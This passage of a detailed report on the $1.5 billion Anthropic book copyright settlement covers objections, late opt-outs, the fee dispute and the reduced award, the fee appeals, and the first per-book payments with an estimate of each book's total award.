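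The opt-out rate has a similar weakness, because one owner could remove a book against a co-owner's wishes, and an owner who never learned of the settlement counts as having stayed in.

### Objections to the notice

Hampton and Chakanga, two objectors with the same lawyer, called the notice a "tool of suppression" that steered authors into the settlement and hid what their claims might be worth. Class counsel replied that the notice gave the full range of statutory damages. Martínez-Olguín agreed and pointed out that the court had reviewed the notice several times and given class counsel precise instructions. Her answer is strongest for the notice sent in December, which Alsup had corrected, and less complete for people who had used the old website.

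Hampton and Chakanga also argued that they had too little time because some court filings, including evidence that they said pointed to willful infringement, had stayed sealed until January 21. Chakanga asked for at least 60 more days, according to thedam.fm's *Authors file objections to Anthropic book settlement*. The final deadline, February 9, was 19 days after the filings became public. Martínez-Olguín found this sufficient because the main rulings had been available throughout and owners had 70 days from the December 1 mailing, more than the 35 days in the court's guidelines.

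Victoria Lee Bishop objected that the notice did not satisfy Section 501(b). Class counsel relied on Alsup's earlier ruling and argued that she had no standing because she had no book on the list. Another objector, Werner, complained that the settlement papers did not explain how to file electronically with the court. Class counsel responded that instructions were publicly available and that filings could be sent on paper.

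On April 8, Martínez-Olguín (2026) gave class counsel two days to put on the public docket some objections that they knew of but had not docketed. Class counsel had raised procedural defects in objections, but in her final order she declined to reject on those grounds any objection docketed by May 14. She overruled the objections to the notice on their merits.

### Late opt-outs

At least ten people tried to opt out after the February 9 deadline. Class counsel argued that neither the distribution plan nor the schedule allowed late opt-outs. In May, Martínez-Olguín told Anthropic to explain why she should not honor the late requests, according to a news report reposted by Currier (2026). She then considered whether each person had shown "excusable neglect", the Ninth Circuit's test for extending the deadline, and granted only two of the requests.

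One was Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish. She learned of the settlement from a friend on February 10 and spoke to a lawyer two days later, but a stroke kept her from sending her request until March 30. She said she could not understand the notice and had received no Spanish translation, though the early version of the notice had a line in Spanish with a phone number for requesting one. The other was her nephew and co-author, Castells, who said he never received a notice. He heard about the case from Esquivel and opted out on February 16.

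Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, did not ask to opt out until June 30. JND had mailed him the full notice on December 1, a reminder in March and another notice in April, all to the address on his state bar profile, and none was returned. He had also asked his publisher about the settlement on April 17. Martínez-Olguín denied his request, saying that letting him leave so late would undermine the settlement's finality. She also denied his alternative request to object because he had missed that deadline too.

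## Lawyers' fees, final approval and payment

At the first hearing, on September 8, 2025, Alsup warned that there would be "not one penny paid to any lawyer except class counsel". Nelson asked to return to the subject later because he thought the coordination counsel had helped the whole class. Alsup said he could reconsider but would "probably never" pay the extra lawyers from the fund, and that they were working at their own risk.

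The agreement capped class counsel's fee request at 25 percent of the settlement, or $375 million. Class counsel promised at that hearing to collect their fee as money went out to class members, not as it came in from Anthropic.

Later that month, Alsup asked in writing whether anyone was paying a law firm for work on the case or expected to. Class counsel said no, apart from any fees the court might award on a petition, and said the same of the coordination counsel. This answer allowed for the other firms to seek fees, but class counsel did not mention sharing a percentage of their own award.

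### The $300 million request

In December 2025 class counsel asked for $300 million, or 20 percent of the fund. Judges often test fee requests against the lodestar, the hours the lawyers reasonably worked multiplied by reasonable hourly rates. The fee divided by the lodestar is the multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, lawyers earn twice their normal rates, usually because they won a good result and risked earning nothing.

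Class counsel described their request as a "20% fee to Class Counsel" with a multiplier of 9.32. Alsup read the supporting declarations and found that a quarter of the money was for firms he had never appointed.

| Recipient | Share of the fund | Amount | Multiplier, as Alsup calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class counsel | 15% | $225 million | About 8 |
| Edelson, Oppenheim + Zebrak, and Cowan DeBaets | 5% | $75 million | About 11, 14 or 96, depending on the firm |

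At a multiplier of 96, an hour that a lawyer normally bills at $1,000 would cost the class $96,000. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak had coordinated with publishers, and Cowan DeBaets had coordinated with authors. Class counsel also planned to pass $137,431.40 to two firms that a textbook authors' association had hired.

### Alsup's December 23 memorandum

Alsup was days away from taking inactive status and would not decide the request himself, so he set out his views for his successor in the *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He opposed paying the three firms anything, whether directly from the fund or out of class counsel's award. He also thought $225 million was far too much for class counsel, because the size of the settlement was due more to the number of class members than to counsel's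 efforts.

Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak said their "mandate" came from a notice class counsel had filed before the settlement, announcing their role. "A law firm cannot appoint itself class counsel by showing up," Alsup replied. Cowan DeBaets said it had been co-counsel from the start, but it first formally appeared in the case the day before the September hearing.

Alsup thought class counsel could have done most of the three firms' work, and he had never checked the firms for conflicts of interest. He also objected that publishers would normally pay their own lawyers, and that paying the firms from the fund would in effect give those publishers a better deal than everyone else.

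He also complained that the class notice had not mentioned fees for other firms. That point is weaker, because the notice said lawyers might request up to 25 percent, which was more than all the firms together were now seeking.

Alsup's most serious concern was "a genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the firms inflated fees for using their influence with publishers and authors to support the settlement. That support mattered because Anthropic could terminate the deal if owners withdrew too many books. Alsup inferred the danger from the multipliers, the fee-splitting agreement and the firms' connections. He cited no message or witness showing that anyone had bought support, and class counsel had already given another account of the firms' work, including help building the Works List.

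He ordered every firm seeking fees to file a public declaration by noon on December 30. Each had to disclose any agreement or proposal to share fees, in this case or in other class actions involving the same parties or class members, and any arrangement that would give some class members a better recovery than others. The firms also had to preserve their emails and messages on these subjects.

Alsup also suggested that his successor have an independent lawyer, such as Harold McElhinny, the special master for discovery, investigate the fee petitions. He recommended longer deadlines for objections and opt-outs, so that class members could consider the problems before deciding what to do. Both deadlines later moved.

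In March 2026, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser told the court that the parties had no agreements to modify the settlement, citing eight filings made after Alsup's order. Their statement was about the deal with Anthropic and did not address whether the other firms' fees were a reward for winning support.

Martínez-Olguín mentioned no investigation in her final order and made no finding on Alsup's suspicion. She did find that the settlement was free of collusion, but for this she cited Alsup's October opinion, which he wrote before class counsel filed the fee petition.

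### The new judge's decision on fees

The court randomly reassigned the case to Martínez-Olguín, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. On March 19, class counsel reduced their request to $187.5 million, or 12.5 percent of the fund, and based the lodestar only on their own two firms' work. This cut the total fee request by more than a third, though class counsel's own share fell by only a sixth, from $225 million.

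Class counsel pointed out that they were now asking for half the Ninth Circuit's usual 25 percent benchmark. They also stressed the settlement's record size and the risk they had taken in a new area of law. Martínez-Olguín heard the arguments on May 14, after moving the fairness hearing from April 23, and ruled on July 20.

She decided that a percentage of such a large fund would give the lawyers a windfall, so she started from the lodestar instead:

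1. **Hours.** Class counsel had worked 22,490.6 hours by December 1, 2025, and expected to work another 11,891 through February 2027, for a total of 34,381.6.
2. **Lodestar.** At hourly rates from $550 to $2,250, the total came to $27,082,963, an average of about $788 an hour.
3. **Multiplier.** The request for $187.5 million implied a multiplier of 6.92. Martínez-Olguín allowed 3.75.
4. **Fee.** $27,082,963 × 3.75 = $101,561,111, or about 6.8 percent of the $1.5 billion.

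The multiplier rewarded the lawyers for the quality of their work, the result and the risk of losing. It was still near the top of the range of 1 to 4 that the Ninth Circuit has described as usual, and brought their average pay to about $2,950 an hour. Lawyers in a $1.976 billion settlement for college athletes received 20 percent of the fund, at a multiplier that class counsel put at 3.3 or 3.4. Alsup had once allowed a multiplier of 5.5 in a case against Wells Fargo, but those lawyers had taken the case to trial and defended it through two appeals.

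Class counsel argued that they had worked efficiently and had uncovered more of Anthropic's downloading, which enlarged the class. Martínez-Olguín thought any competent class counsel should do both. She saw no need for a percentage fee, because the multiplier could reward them for settling quickly.

More than a third of the hours in the lodestar were estimates of future work. Martínez-Olguín therefore withheld 10 percent of the fee, about $10.2 million, until the parties account for how they distributed the settlement money. They must file that report within 21 days of substantially completing the distribution. If the lawyers' actual lodestar is lower than predicted, she can refuse to release some or all of the withheld fee.

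She refused to pay the unappointed firms, for the reasons Alsup had given. She also rejected $340,000 in expenses because other firms had contributed that money to the litigation.

| Item | Final request | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Class counsel's fee | $187,500,000 | $101,561,111 |
| Past expenses | $2,975,197 | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for future costs | $18,220,000 | $18,220,000, with court approval for each payment |
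| Awards to three class representatives | $50,000 each | $15,000 each |

The class representatives had searched their records, given depositions and helped negotiate the settlement. Martínez-Olguín accepted that they deserved some payment for this work, but saw no risk of retaliation that would justify $50,000. The cut saved the class $105,000, or about 23 cents per claimed book. Reducing the lawyers' fee from the original $300 million left about $441 more per claimed book.

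### Objections to the settlement

Martínez-Olguín counted 54 objections and comments, including some from people who supported the settlement and some from people outside the class. She overruled every objection.

Many objectors thought the settlement was too small. They compared roughly $3,000 a book with the statutory maximum of $150,000, and argued that $1.5 billion would not deter a company as valuable as Anthropic. Like Alsup, Martínez-Olguín pointed to the risks of a trial. She added that even if the plaintiffs won, a very large award of statutory damages to a large class might have raised constitutional problems.

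This answers the comparison with a hypothetical verdict. She did not separately consider whether the payment would deter other AI companies. Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors remained dissatisfied after the ruling and thought the payment was small compared with the continuing threat from AI companies.

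Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit authors in Claude's answers or set up a licensing system. Martínez-Olguín held that these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide and noted the limits of the release.

Another group wanted the settlement to cover more books, arguing that the registration requirement shut out independent authors and small publishers, who often do not register their works. Eight Italian publishers also filed objections. Bishop argued that the class wrongly excluded more than two million foreign and other works without US registrations, according to AI Law Wiki.

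Martínez-Olguín answered that owners of unlisted books had no standing to object, because they kept their right to sue. That right may be worth little to many of them, because without timely registration they would have to prove actual losses, or profits that Anthropic made from their books.

Class counsel defended the completeness of the list by pointing out that Anthropic could have added about 17,000 books without paying more. Each addition would have settled another possible claim, so Anthropic's decision not to add more suggests that few eligible books were missing. However, the company might not have been able to identify every one.

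Objectors also said the distribution plan favored publishers. Bishop criticized the default even split and the possibility that publishers would receive money authors never claimed. She and another objector, Ruden, thought the special master, Cheng, might side with publishers. Class counsel replied that the even split was optional and that publishers could not take authors' awards or prevent authors from recovering.

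That reply was overstated. Under the distribution plan, an author's uncashed check eventually goes to the co-owner who filed the claim, and a publisher could have removed a whole book from the settlement by opting out. In response to the complaint about Cheng, Martínez-Olguín said the court had reviewed his qualifications and his declaration that he had no conflicts. She approved the plan as fair but did not discuss Bishop's criticism of the default split or the uncashed checks.

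She also wrote that nobody had challenged the adequacy of the class representatives, although class counsel had listed such a challenge among Bishop's complaints. Bishop said she was not a class member, which may explain the discrepancy.

### The appeals

No class member filed a timely appeal, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) of September 2. The only notices of appeal came from the firms that Martínez-Olguín had refused to pay. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak filed one, and Cowan DeBaets filed the other. Werner, who had objected to the settlement, mailed a request to appeal on August 25, six days after the deadline. Class counsel asked the judge to deny it.

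The publishers' firms said they would focus on fees, but their notice referred to the entire judgment. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, thought this made the scope of the appeal unclear. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026) treated it as a fee appeal that would not delay payment. Class counsel and Anthropic agreed that both appeals concerned only fees and that the settlement had taken effect.

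Owners could still receive less if the firms won their appeals and the Ninth Circuit took their fees from the fund. Even the full $75 million the firms originally sought would come to about $167 per claimed book. Class counsel said Anthropic's last installment would easily cover any reserve needed for the appeals.

### The first payments

By August 19, 2026, Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion, or 70 percent of the settlement, plus interest. One of its $450 million installments had come due early under a clause that applied once the company raised enough money. Class counsel expected to start paying owners by November 15, but the date slipped to the week of November 23.

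The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website told claimants to expect a notice on November 13 if at least one of their books was ready for payment. They had until November 20 to dispute how a book's award was split between co-owners. An owner who disputed the split would not lose the award, but the book would move to a later payment round.

The payments went out, and the novelist Courtney Milan had received hers by November 26, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), which cited The Verge. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, said it was passing its share on to the writers of about 400 books it owned outright.

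EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) reported that the publisher Bloomsbury received £7.2 million ($9.3 million) as its first payment. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the Works List, so it received about $660 per title, less than the $1,102 that would have been half of one book's first installment. Some of its titles were therefore probably unpaid, or brought the company less than half the award.

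The first installment was $2,203.56 a book, roughly 70 percent of the expected total. Class counsel started with the money they expected to have in the fund, about $1.083 billion including interest, and subtracted 70 percent of their fee, the expenses, the cost reserve and the service awards, then divided the remaining $991 million by 449,731 claimed books.

### What one book should receive in total

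The full award can be estimated before interest by subtracting every approved deduction from the $1.5 billion fund:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Class counsel's fee | −$101,561,111 |
| Past expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Cost reserve | −$18,220,000 |
| Service awards | −$45,000 |
| Left for owners | $1,377,538,692 |

That would be about $2,855 per book if divided among all 482,460 listed books, about $3,127 if divided among the 440,490 claimed by April 16, and about $3,063 using the final count of 449,731.

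The final count is the right one to use because owners of claimed books share the money that would have gone to unclaimed books. This adds about $208 to each award, and the first installment already reflects the increase.

The roughly $33 million in interest that class counsel expected the fund to have earned by mid-November adds about $73 a book to the estimate. If the deductions stay the same, a second installment of about $933 would bring the total to about $3,136, plus interest on Anthropic's last payment. These figures are per book, so an author and publisher who split the award evenly would each get about $1,568.

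That last $450 million was due by September 2027. Anthropic's stock market listing brought the deadline forward, as Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported. Faisal put the new deadline at around December 19, 2026, 30 days after the company's shares began trading. Owners still in dispute may wait longer, and the Authors Guild has warned that many publishers are contesting authors' shares of out-of-print books.
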